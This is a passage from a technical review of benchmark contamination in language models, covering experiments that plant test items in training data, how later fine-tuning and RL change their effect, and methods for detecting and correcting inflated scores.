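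With one copy of the test set, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues note that no amount of computation could achieve this on the clean corpus, but only if the fitted curve continues indefinitely. That assumption calls for caution because each curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to at most five model sizes, with one training run per point. A loss of 3.594 also means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of under 3%, and a larger model with more mathematics in its corpus would probably do much better.

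The lower loss also does not prove that the models remembered particular problems, because every test problem was in the contaminated data, leaving no unseen items for comparison. One copy of MATH contains 5,000 examples of how people set out competition solutions, and learning that style would lower the loss on new problems too. Planting MATH's training problems in a matching run would have shown how much of the fall in loss came from style. With one copy, accuracy barely rose even though the loss fell.

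Memorised written solutions are fragile because a single wrong token can stop the model from reproducing the rest. If the model had a 99% chance of producing each correct token, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. The experiments showed a similar pattern when the team raised the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. With 316 copies in the pretraining data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of around 400. A leak that inflates a multiple-choice score may therefore have much less effect on a test with long written answers, depending on how the evaluators sample them.

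### Why a leak can be both potent and negligible

Some of these results suggest that a few copies ruin a benchmark, and others that a dozen have no effect. *The Contamination Paradox*, a workshop paper by some of the same researchers, attributes the difference to a model's capacity to memorise the test, which grows with model size, and its incentive to do so. The incentive is the amount by which memorising the test would reduce the average training loss.

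Let d be the share of training tokens that belong to the benchmark. If memorising them lowers their loss by Δ per token, the average loss falls by

dΔ.

For the largest MATH model, one copy gives d = 0.02%. Even if memorisation lowered the loss on each copied token by 3.6, the average loss would fall by only 0.0007. With 100 copies, it would fall by 0.07. Adding fresh text reduces d. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the effect of this dilution by holding the number of copies fixed and training for up to 16 times as long. More fresh data lowered MATH loss for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones.

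The next table converts the multiple-choice results into copies per billion training tokens. The first five rows come from Bordt and colleagues, and the last two from Bordt and Pawelczyk.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Copies | Copies per billion tokens | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 4 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 124 million | 5 billion | 12 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 124 million | 37 billion | 12 | 0.32 | Within error |
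| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 4 | 0.26 | 15.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 4 | 0.13 | 15.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 4 | 0.02 | About 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 144 | 0.69 | 19 |

Lower density means a smaller gain for a given model, but density alone is a poor predictor across models. At roughly 0.3 copies per billion tokens, the 774-million-parameter model gained 15.6 points and the 124-million-parameter model gained nothing measurable. The last row is harder to explain by size, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model had more than five times the density of the 1.6-billion-parameter one but gained only a little more. The two differ in architecture, data, batch size and learning-rate schedule, and Magar and Schwartz had already found that larger batches weaken the effect. These experiments do not establish a safe number of copies per billion tokens.

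If the baker question occurred a hundred times in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would be 0.017 occurrences per billion tokens, about the density at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1 point. A 7-billion-parameter model would probably gain more, but nobody has measured how much. If all hundred occurrences were in midtraining, the density would be one per billion tokens, and the model would have little training left in which to forget them.

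### The Hubble models

The largest public experiment of this kind is *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models. The standard model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the perturbed model on the same text in almost the same order, with planted passages, biographies and test items. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Researchers can compare the two models' scores on any item to see how the leak changed the perturbed model's score. Wei, Li and colleagues later used the pairs to develop methods for correcting contaminated scores.

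The team assigned each item at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer items at the higher counts. Before planting the items, they removed 7,540 training documents that already matched planted text, so that the counts would be accurate. They inserted each copy as its own document between two existing documents. The planted text totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.016% of the larger corpus.

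With 100 billion training tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PIQA, HellaSwag and PopQA, a set of factual questions. With 500 billion, the same effect required more copies on nearly every task. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this longer run is still less than four times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, so it tests dilution over much less training than is common today. That model also memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter one at each number of copies.

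In six smaller models, retention depended on when the items were planted. When the team planted items only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not retained them. When they planted the same items only in the last quarter, it retained more than a model with copies spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues had found the strongest effect for questions whose copies happened to be evenly spaced, but they compared chance differences within one random arrangement and never put all the copies at the end of training. Magar and Schwartz found instead that early copies raised BERT's score the most. Their learning rate fell towards zero during training, so late copies changed the weights very little. When they kept the rate constant, late copies had more effect.

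Planting items rarely improved performance on other items. The perturbed models did no better than their clean counterparts on held-back questions, except for small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, and they did worse on WinoGrande. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences in which a small change in wording reverses the answer, so a model that has memorised one sentence is likely to give the same, incorrect answer to its partner. The perturbed models did worse on these partner sentences than on unrelated unseen ones.

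Changing an item's format removed the benefit of having trained on it. The team planted some WinoGrande items as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested planted items in the other format, the model did worse than on unseen items. The more copies of a multiple-choice version they planted, the further accuracy fell on the sentence version.

### Near-copies and paraphrases

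Most planted items are exact copies, but real duplicates often differ by a few words. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much such near-copies add to a model's memorization of the original. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens, inserted ten versions of each into a book, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one epoch. One version was the original, and the other nine each had R tokens replaced. They then scored how well the model's loss distinguished the original sequences from similar ones it had never trained on, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect.

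| Versions in the training data | Detection score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Original and nine near-copies, 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Original and nine near-copies, 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

Nine near-copies with four replaced tokens thus provided about 90% of the benefit of nine more exact copies. Near-copies with almost a third of the tokens replaced provided 29%. Imperial College London's later summary of the group's work, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, gives a figure of 60% to 80% when 10% of the text has changed.

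If a near-copy counts as a fraction ρ of an exact one, the effective number of copies is

k = exact copies + ρ × near-copies.

Suppose a corpus has 10 verbatim worksheets with the baker question and 30 that say "cartons" or change the spelling. With ρ = 0.7, together they have the same effect on the model as 31 exact copies, but a search for exact text finds only 10. Such near-copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues examined sequences that occur more than once in the Pile and found that almost 30% also had a version with up to four tokens changed. Researchers who count only exact duplicates can therefore attribute the effect of 31 copies to 10.

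The fraction ρ measures recognition of a token sequence, and nobody has shown that it carries over to test scores. It also applies to text that keeps most of its wording. The crates version of the baker question shares almost no wording with the original, so its fragments cannot reinforce the original in the same way, and any benefit would have to come from the shared meaning.

Wei and colleagues tested that possibility by planting paraphrases of MMLU items instead of copies. They had GPT-4.1 mini write multiple paraphrases of each item and trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The models failed to answer the original questions, but a model trained on paraphrases of invented biographies could supply a person's details in response to new prompts. When each biography was planted many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying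 these details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies.

The contrast suggests that pretraining on paraphrases can teach a fact attached to a distinctive name before it can teach the answer to an exam question. This pattern may not hold for stronger models. Bordt and colleagues left paraphrases out of their own experiments because small models are worse at using related text, so a null result could understate the danger in a realistic run. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that gained 31 points on MMLU from reworded items had much more capacity and also received a far higher dose.

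### Which real routes the experiments cover

Nearly all these designs plant exact copies of test items, with the right answer, at random positions. Bordt and colleagues chose this design to imitate separate documents that each quote a question, which it does well. The table pairs each of the other routes with the closest experiment.

| Route into a real corpus | Closest planted version | Main difference |
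|---|---|---|
| Web pages that quote an item | Exact copies between documents | No surrounding page, wrong answers or missing answers |
| A complete test file | Repeated copies of MATH | Problems shuffled instead of kept in file order |
| Selected pages repeated late in training | Hubble items in the last quarter | Same web text throughout, with no switch to a curated mix |
| Templates | WinoGrande in two formats; Palavalli and colleagues' reformatted items | One or two formats per item |
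| Model-written rewrites | Hubble's MMLU paraphrases | Every rewrite starts from the test item |
| Translations | Yao and colleagues' translated test sets | Training continues until the model has memorised the set |
| Source documents | None in these studies | – |

The row for rewrites is the most relevant to contamination that filters miss. A paraphrase generated from an MMLU question is much closer to the test than most of the semantic duplicates in Olmo's data. But an Olmo model trains on thousands of worked programming exercises, while the Hubble models trained on a few planted questions in a corpus of general web text. Pretraining experiments have yet to plant these looser duplicates in realistic numbers and train a model large enough to learn from them.

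## What later training does to leaked items

Most planting experiments test the model right after pretraining or after a single fine-tuning run. But most people use models that have also gone through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, and either stage can change how much an earlier leak adds to the score. Clean fine-tuning could overwrite what a model remembers of a test item, or make the memory more useful by giving the model practice at the task where it applies, and researchers have found evidence of both effects.

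### A gap that closed and reopened

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) follows the same leak through several stages of training. The study used four released base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued pretraining each model on 25 billion tokens of web text, maths solutions and code. They then repeated this from the same base models, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets inserted at random positions in the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models therefore trained on about 23 billion clean tokens after the last copy.

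The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores jumped while it was training on the copies, especially on MBPP, then fell back to the clean model's level. At the end of continued pretraining, the contaminated and clean versions of all the models scored about the same, so at that point the five copies appeared to have done no harm.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions of each model the same clean post-training. One experiment used SFT on worked solutions from the benchmark's own training split. The other used GRPO, a form of RL in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and learns to favour those that earn above-average rewards. Simple rules set the rewards, mainly for correct answers and proper formatting.

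After post-training, the contaminated version led by more than 2 percentage points in every reported comparison except one, the smallest Qwen model after SFT on GSM8K. The largest lead was about 4 points. SFT reopened the gap more than RL did for every model except the smallest Qwen.

Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the clean text had hidden the leaked information without erasing it. Research on other kinds of memorised text makes this plausible. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data made it reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that some email addresses a model had memorised and then forgotten became recoverable again when later training data shared n-grams with them.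 GSM8K's training questions share many phrases with its test questions, so training on them might make leaked test questions recoverable in a similar way, but nobody has tested this.

### Leaked answers or a better model?

The planted copies were also good training material, so the contaminated models might simply have become better at maths and programming. To check, Kocyigit and Yildirim tested every model on a related benchmark that they had not planted. For GSM8K this was GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions, and for MBPP it was HumanEval. For the maths tests they computed

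d = (C₁ − K₁) − (C₂ − K₂),

where C is the contaminated model's score, K is the clean model's score, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for GSM8K and GSMPlus. A positive d means that the leak helped more on the leaked test than on the related one.

Suppose after SFT the contaminated model scores 63% on GSM8K and the clean one 60%, while on GSMPlus they score 41% and 40.5%. Then d = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points, and most of the GSM8K lead is specific to the leaked questions. If the contaminated model scored 43% on GSMPlus instead, d would be 0.5 points.

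The real results after SFT resembled the first case, with almost no extra advantage on the related tests. After RL, the contaminated models also led on GSMPlus and HumanEval, though by less. Kocyigit and Yildirim infer that RL turned part of the leak into more general ability.

The GSMPlus result only weakly supports that inference. If the baker question were in GSM8K, GSMPlus might contain a version with 14 rolls in each box, so training on the original would already have exposed a model to the set-up and the method. HumanEval is a better control because its tasks are not edits of MBPP tasks.

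The contaminated models' lead may also come from the format of the questions. The planted copies and the SFT examples for GSM8K used the exact evaluation prompt, so SFT made both versions of a model familiar with it. The RL runs used a different prompt, so a contaminated model could have kept an advantage in handling the evaluation prompt, which would also help on GSMPlus. The base models showed no such advantage before RL, which counts against this explanation unless RL restored it. Planting GSM8K's training questions in the same prompt would show how much of the lead comes from the format.

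### How certain is a two-point gap?

For each gap, Kocyigit and Yildirim give a 95% interval that extends on either side by

1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), with SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is a model's accuracy, n is the number of questions, and SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the contaminated and clean scores. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If both models score around 60%, each standard error is 1.35 points and the interval extends 3.7 points either way. A 2-point lead would then be compatible with no effect at all. For a test of 500 programming tasks and scores around 50%, the interval extends 6.2 points.

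The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so the interval is probably too wide as a measure of test-set error. The interval also leaves out variation between training seeds, the random choices that make two runs of the same recipe differ. With one contaminated and one clean run per model, a small lead could be due to chance differences between the runs. The SFT and RL results share a starting point, so the same chance difference could appear in both. The best evidence for resurfacing is that nearly all the gaps across four models are in the same direction.

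The trend with model size is less certain. After SFT, d grew with size, while after RL it shrank and became negative. However, each model family has only two sizes. The smallest model was also trained on 46 tokens of clean text per parameter, and the largest on fewer than 6. Bordt and colleagues found that larger models need more new text to forget an item during pretraining, so the 4-billion-parameter model may have had more left to recover. This could explain the trend after SFT but not the opposite one after RL.

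### When fine-tuning weakens the leak

Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their MATH-contaminated models on the benchmark's training problems, then measured loss on the test solutions. Fine-tuning lowered the loss for models trained with fewer than 10 planted copies, had no effect at 10 copies, and raised the loss above 10.

To find out why, they also measured loss on altered test problems that the models had never seen. Fine-tuning lowered that loss in 14 of 17 combinations of model size and copy count. So the models got better at new problems while forgetting the planted ones, and with many copies, the forgetting outweighed the improvement.

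Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a lower test score after SFT, usually a bad sign, may mean that the effect of contamination is fading. That interpretation needs support from results on new problems, because a badly chosen fine-tuning recipe can also lower scores.

A leak can still help a model after fine-tuning raises its loss on the leaked items. Suppose fine-tuning raises a contaminated model's loss on leaked solutions from 0.1 to 0.6 and lowers a clean model's from 3.0 to 2.2. The contaminated model's loss is still 1.6 lower. Schaeffer and colleagues' result describes how one model changes, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim's describes the gap between two models, so both can be right.

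The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can close the gap comes from programming. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 150-million-parameter GPT-2 model on Java or Python functions. For the contaminated version, they added a task's test inputs paired with the correct outputs. They made 20 passes through the data, so the model was trained on each planted pair about 20 times. They then fine-tuned it for 50 passes on up to 100,000 examples of the task.

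The scores below for translation from Java to C# use CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program matches a reference solution in wording and structure. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 100.

| Stage | Contaminated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.5 | 10.0 |
| After full fine-tuning | 34.0 | 34.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the clean model's score by 24 points and lowered the contaminated model's by more than 7. It similarly raised the loss of Schaeffer and colleagues' heavily contaminated models. Across all the programming tasks, the contaminated model had a significant lead before fine-tuning and none afterwards. CodeBLEU gives higher scores to answers that closely match the reference, as memorised answers do, so substantial remaining memorisation would probably have raised the contaminated model's score.

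With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the contaminated model usually kept its lead for about five epochs, and the lead then faded as training approached 50 epochs. Yang, Lin and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, so a single lucky run is a less likely explanation.

They also planted inputs alone, outputs alone, and both in separate places. None of these raised scores significantly after fine-tuning. They then tested two larger released models, LLaMA and StarCoder, on code from the models' own training data, without fine-tuning them. Again, none of the three raised scores significantly. When the input and output had appeared together, those models scored 6% to 22% higher on code generation than on versions with renamed variables and functions. This fits the GPT-2 results before fine-tuning, though some of the difference may come from the new names being less natural.

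Yang, Lin and colleagues conclude that developers who fine-tune small pretrained models for a programming task don't need to worry much about leaks in pretraining. That is reasonable when fine-tuning lasts as long as theirs did, but it doesn't extend to a chat model whose developers spread a few epochs of SFT over thousands of different tasks.

### Can the three results fit together?

The experiments differ in almost every setting that could matter.

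| | Kocyigit and Yildirim | Schaeffer and colleagues | Yang, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model fine-tuned | 4 billion parameters | 344 million | 150 million |
| Stage of planting | Early in continued pretraining | Throughout pretraining | Throughout pretraining |
| Clean pretraining afterwards | About 23 billion tokens | None | None |
| Task | School maths, short Python programs | Competition maths | Code translation, generation and summaries |
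| Measure | Gap in correct answers | Change in loss | Gap in similarity to a reference |
| Effect of fine-tuning | Gap reopened | Loss fell with few copies, rose with many | Gap closed |

The length of fine-tuning explains part of the disagreement. The Java-to-C# model trained on 10,300 examples for 50 epochs, or 515,000 examples in all. Kocyigit and Yildirim's RL runs made one pass through GSM8K's 7,473 training questions, and their SFT runs used about the same number of updates, so their experiment is much closer to the light fine-tuning that did not remove the GPT-2 model's lead.

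But length cannot explain why the gap before fine-tuning was near zero in one experiment and at its largest in the other. The difference probably comes from the clean pretraining. The Qwen and Gemma models trained on billions of other tokens after the planted data, while the GPT-2 model went straight to the test. Clean text may stop a model from using a leaked answer, a little fine-tuning on the task may bring the answer back, and much more fine-tuning may overwrite it or make it unnecessary.

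*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives this account some support with an experiment on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning taught a network to stop using some of the grammar's rules. When the network was retrained on the full grammar, it recovered those rules faster than a network starting from scratch learned them, but recovery took longer after longer fine-tuning. The experiment used grammar rules rather than test answers, and no published experiment appears to have followed one benchmark leak through all three phases.

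The dose also differs. Schaeffer and colleagues found no effect from SFT at ten copies of MATH, which made up 0.2% of their largest model's training data and about 2% of their smallest model's. Five copies of GSM8K in 25 billion tokens come to roughly 0.005%, assuming about 200 tokens for each question and solution. The 10-copy threshold therefore can't be used as a general rule. A useful next experiment would be to save checkpoints of matched contaminated and clean models throughout a long SFT run, with several seeds and doses.

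### Rewards that carry no information

RL also seems to bring out answers that researchers didn't deliberately add to the training data. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on maths benchmarks even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had already memorised many of the answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, neither model completed any.

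Random rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score but gave Llama little or no benefit. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random ones produced no reliable gain, and inverted ones damaged the model. They conclude that random rewards helped on MATH-500 only because Qwen could retrieve memorised answers.

The completion test is strong evidence of exposure, but it does not show how much of the RL gain came from memory. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen scored far lower with its official chat template, and that much of the apparent RL gain came from adapting to it. Arithmetic expressions are also a very different test from competition problems.

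In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of retrieval inside the model. During RL with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Changing the activity of certain neurons in Qwen's middle layers could strengthen or weaken the effect.

This supports the memory explanation, but Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. Some of those improvements could instead have come from better formatting, which is how they explain a small gain on LiveMathBench.

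### Contamination that detectors no longer see

Later training can also hide a leak from detectors. Many of them check whether a model gives unusually high probabilities to a test item or its solution. Pretraining and SFT leave this trace because they directly train the model to predict the given text.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that RL on clean problems weakened these traces in models that had trained on test items during SFT, but left much of the score inflation. Before RL, the contaminated version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 8.8 points higher than the clean version on six benchmarks. After both went through clean RL, it led by 5.0 points. A negative result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a finished reasoning model is clean. Checkpoints from before RL would give auditors stronger evidence.

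Test items can also leak into the RL data, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did for Olmo 3. The model then learns from rewards for its own attempts and does not need to see a reference solution. In the same study, adding test questions to a short RL stage had no significant effect on scores, while adding them to SFT had a much larger effect. Longer RL might have a larger effect.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, tried to detect leaks of this kind. They planted half of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in a large RL dataset and ran similar experiments with logic puzzles. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random leaked item above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A perplexity detector averaged 0.51 and 0.53 on two 7-billion-parameter models.

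Their own method asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it the solution and asks for a different one. It compares the model's uncertainty at each token of the two answers. A close match suggests that RL has fixed the model on one line of reasoning, which they expect to happen more often with leaked problems. The method's AUC averaged 0.70 and 0.64, which is too low to identify individual leaked items reliably. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so an AUC of 0.7 on one of them has a standard error of about 0.1.

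Leaks in RL data are harder to detect when the model was already exposed to the test questions in pretraining. Tao and colleagues put half of GSM8K's test set into the RL data of a small Qwen model whose pretraining data probably included some of the questions. Their detector worked much better on the questions with the weakest signs of earlier exposure. They judged those signs by perplexity, which is unreliable, so the experiment only roughly separates the pretraining leak from the RL leak.

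## Comparing simulated contamination with the natural kind

Researchers who plant test items can measure score inflation directly, because they also train a clean model. A released model has no clean twin. To find out how much natural leaks raised its score, researchers can borrow a figure from a simulation that resembles the real leak, or try to estimate the effect from the released model and its data. Either way, they want to know

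inflation = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − yᵢ*),

where n is the number of test items, yᵢ is 1 if the model answers item i correctly and 0 if it does not, and yᵢ* is the result it would have had without the leak. In a simulation, researchers observe both terms. With natural contamination they observe only yᵢ.

### What a simulation has to match

Earlier experiments show that at least six conditions can change the size of contamination's effect. A simulated result applies to natural contamination only to the extent that these conditions are similar in both.

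| Condition | Why it matters | Natural contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the text | Exact copies of MBPP tasks helped mainly with those tasks; reworded ones helped almost as much with other tasks | Copies, paraphrases, translations and independent solutions in unknown proportions |
| Dose | In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 4 copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19 | Differs from item to item, and text searches miss reworded copies |
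| Timing | Small Hubble models retained nothing from items planted only in the first quarter of training | Web copies arrive throughout the run; curated and synthetic versions often arrive late |
| Presence of the answer | GPT-2 small gained significantly when the planted text included answers | Many pages give the right answer, and others give none or a wrong one |
| Which items leak | Leaked hard items inflate a score more than leaked easy ones | Probably not a random selection |
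| Later training | A lead that had vanished by the end of continued pretraining came back after fine-tuning | Several stages of SFT and RL, which can contain leaks of their own |

Nearly every simulation chooses the leaked items at random. This makes seen and unseen items comparable, but real leaks can favor easier items. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo's training data. The difficulty ratings come from human contestants, so the models' exposure can't have produced this pattern. If a model would have solved most of the leaked problems anyway, the leak adds little to its score, and a simulation with randomly chosen items overstates the effect.

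The number of copies also interacts with model size. In the MATH experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, extra training on fresh text began to raise a 34-million-parameter model's loss on the test set at about 32 planted copies, but at 93 million parameters it did so at a single copy. A number of copies that seems harmless at one model size may therefore not be harmless at another.

Simulations can get closer to natural contamination by training on the web pages that contain the leaked test material. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues mention an experiment in which Google fine-tuned a model on websites that contained HellaSwag extracts. This preserves the surrounding text and any answers on the pages, but fine-tuning still changes how much the model is exposed to the material and when.

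### Estimated performance gain

A cheaper approach needs no training at all. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched a model's pretraining corpus for each test item, divided the items into contaminated and clean ones, and computed the estimated performance gain,

EPG = score on all items − score on items judged clean.

If the search flags a share f of the items, the model's score on all items minus its score on clean items equals f times the difference between its scores on flagged and clean items. This comparison uses the score on clean items as an estimate of what the model would have scored without the leak.

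The result depends on how much of an item has to match. Fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of" turn up in ordinary text, so a low threshold flags many maths problems that never leaked. Singh and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each model and benchmark, taking the one with the highest value of

z = EPG / (σ/√N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. They compared four ways of scoring a match. The most reliable was the length of the longest run of tokens that an item shares with the corpus, as a share of the item. Adding up all the matching fragments worked less well, since they can come from unrelated pages.

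For Llama 1 with 65 billion parameters, the estimated gains were 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 10 or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The smaller Pythia models, trained on the Pile, gained roughly 2 to 8 points. On COPA and SIQA, up to about half the items matched the corpus, but scores did not rise significantly.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, applied a similar method. It counted an item as contaminated if a large enough share of its tokens belonged to 8-token runs found in the pretraining data. The last three columns below give the EPG in percentage points for each model size.

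| Benchmark | Items flagged (%) | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| WorldSense | 73 | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |
| PIQA | 55 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The report gives no estimate for MMLU, HumanEval or MBPP. Matches of 8 tokens were so common in these benchmarks that dividing the items into clean and contaminated was useless.

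The largest estimates are the least believable. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 85.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so an EPG of 41.0 means it scored only 44.9% on the 5% of items judged clean. Those few items may come mostly from the hardest tasks, in which case the gap would exist without any leak. Singh and colleagues describe the method as correlational for this reason. They also suspect a different problem with HellaSwag and PIQA, where the evaluation picks the ending the model considers most probable. Any page containing a phrase from the correct ending could raise that ending's probability, even if the page has nothing to do with the question. Searching many thresholds for a large gap also inflates the estimates.

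### How reworded copies shrink the estimate

EPG can also be far too low, because an n-gram search counts reworded leaks as clean. Suppose a model answers 60% of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly without any leak, and all groups of items are equally hard. If 200 items then leak word for word and another 400 leak in reworded form, and the model gets 90% of the first group and 80% of the second right, its overall score rises to 74%. The true inflation is 14 points. But the search flags only the 200 verbatim items, and the model averages 70% on the other 800, so EPG is only 4 points.

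In general, let v be the share of items that leak verbatim, w the share that leak only in reworded form, p the model's accuracy without a leak and r its accuracy on the reworded leaks. Then

EPG = inflation − w(r − p)/(1 − v).

If all 800 remaining items had leaked in reworded form, the inflation would be 22 points and the EPG would be 2. If rewording made no difference to accuracy, the EPG would be zero no matter how large the inflation was. A near-zero EPG, such as Llama 3's for GSM8K, could therefore mean that the matches were harmless or that the benchmark has leaked so widely that no clean items remain for comparison.

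Practice effects cause the same error even if the search finds every leak. After fine-tuning on exact copies of half of MuSR, Olmo scored 87.9% on the seen mysteries and 87.3% on the unseen ones. The EPG would be 0.3 points, so it would miss nearly all of the rise of about 22 points from the original model's 66.0%, whether that rise counts as contamination or as learning.

### Retraining without the matching documents

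A more direct test is to remove the matching documents from a real corpus and retrain the model. This measures the effect of whatever contamination the search finds, in its natural form, dose and distribution, without assuming that clean and leaked items are equally hard. Two 2026 papers did this, and neither found a clear effect.

Idahl and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the English source text of their translated corpus, once with n-gram decontamination and once without. Throughout training, the two versions scored about the same on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA.

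The experiment had little chance of finding a difference. The filter flagged 34,969 of about 155 million documents, or 0.02% (the paper gives 0.0002%, apparently a percent-sign error). BoolQ had 23,275 matches, far more than any other benchmark, but it was not among the five tests. The two ARC sets had 266 matches in total. The filter also removed a document only if the matching run of words occurred fewer than 10 times in the corpus, so a question copied on forty pages would have stayed in both versions. A small model that trains for about eight Chinchilla multiples also trains long enough to forget a few scattered copies.

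*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* used a larger model and a stricter filter. It started with 630 million documents from the DCLM corpus and removed every one that shared a 13-word run with any of 12 benchmarks, about 820,000 documents (0.13%). It then reran three methods of selecting training text on the remaining documents and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection.

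| Selection method | Accuracy before removal (%) | Accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.26 | 58.77 |
| DSIR, which favours text with the benchmarks' word patterns | 59.42 | 59.88 |
| The paper's own word-frequency filter | 62.39 | 62.17 |

These are averages over seven benchmarks. Two of the three scores rose after decontamination, and all three changes are about the size of the differences between runs that vary only in random seed. The word-frequency filter kept 3.40 points of its 4.13-point advantage over random selection, so verbatim leaks do not explain most of that advantage.

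The paper also concludes that a model trained on the filtered data "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". That is too strong, because the filter looked only for 13 identical words in a row, with the same capitalisation, and did not remove paraphrases or translations. A null result was already likely, since only 161 of the 36,934 test items (0.4%) matched the DCLM data. Even if the leak had turned every one of them from wrong to right, accuracy across all items would have risen by only 0.4 percentage points.

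Let G(v, s) be the gain from v verbatim and s reworded copies. Both experiments estimate

G(v, s) − G(0, s),

whereas the total effect is G(v, s) − G(0, 0). If the reworded copies have already taught the model what it needs, removing the verbatim ones changes nothing, even though contamination may have raised the score considerably. To estimate the total, researchers would have to remove semantic duplicates too, and replace them with unrelated text of similar quality so that the model doesn't lose general practice at the same time.

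The retraining results cast some doubt on the largest EPG figures. HellaSwag is one of the seven benchmarks in the table, so if removing its verbatim matches lowered a model's score by the 14 or 15 points estimated for Llama 3, the average would fall by about 2 points, but it did not. The comparison is loose because Llama 3 is much larger and Meta counted shorter matches in a different corpus. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion that much of the HellaSwag estimate reflects common phrases and differences between items.

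### Spiking a real training run

A developer can plant a few test items in a real training run, instead of simulating the whole leak, and use them to correct the final score. Wei and colleagues proposed this method, which they call spiking, in May 2026. The developer inserts some items at known rates, holds others back, and measures how the model responds to each group after training.

The correction can use two predictions for each test item. One is mᵢ, the probability that the item was in the training data. It comes from a membership detector, which measures how familiar the item's text seems to the model. A raw detector score s is not a probability, so the developer converts it with

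m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b))),

and uses the spiked and held-back items to fit the constants a and b. The other prediction is hᵢ, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. A second language model supplies a measure of the item's difficulty, which the developer calibrates on items known to be clean.

Wei and colleagues compare four estimates of the clean score:

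- The raw score makes no correction: (1/n) Σ yᵢ.
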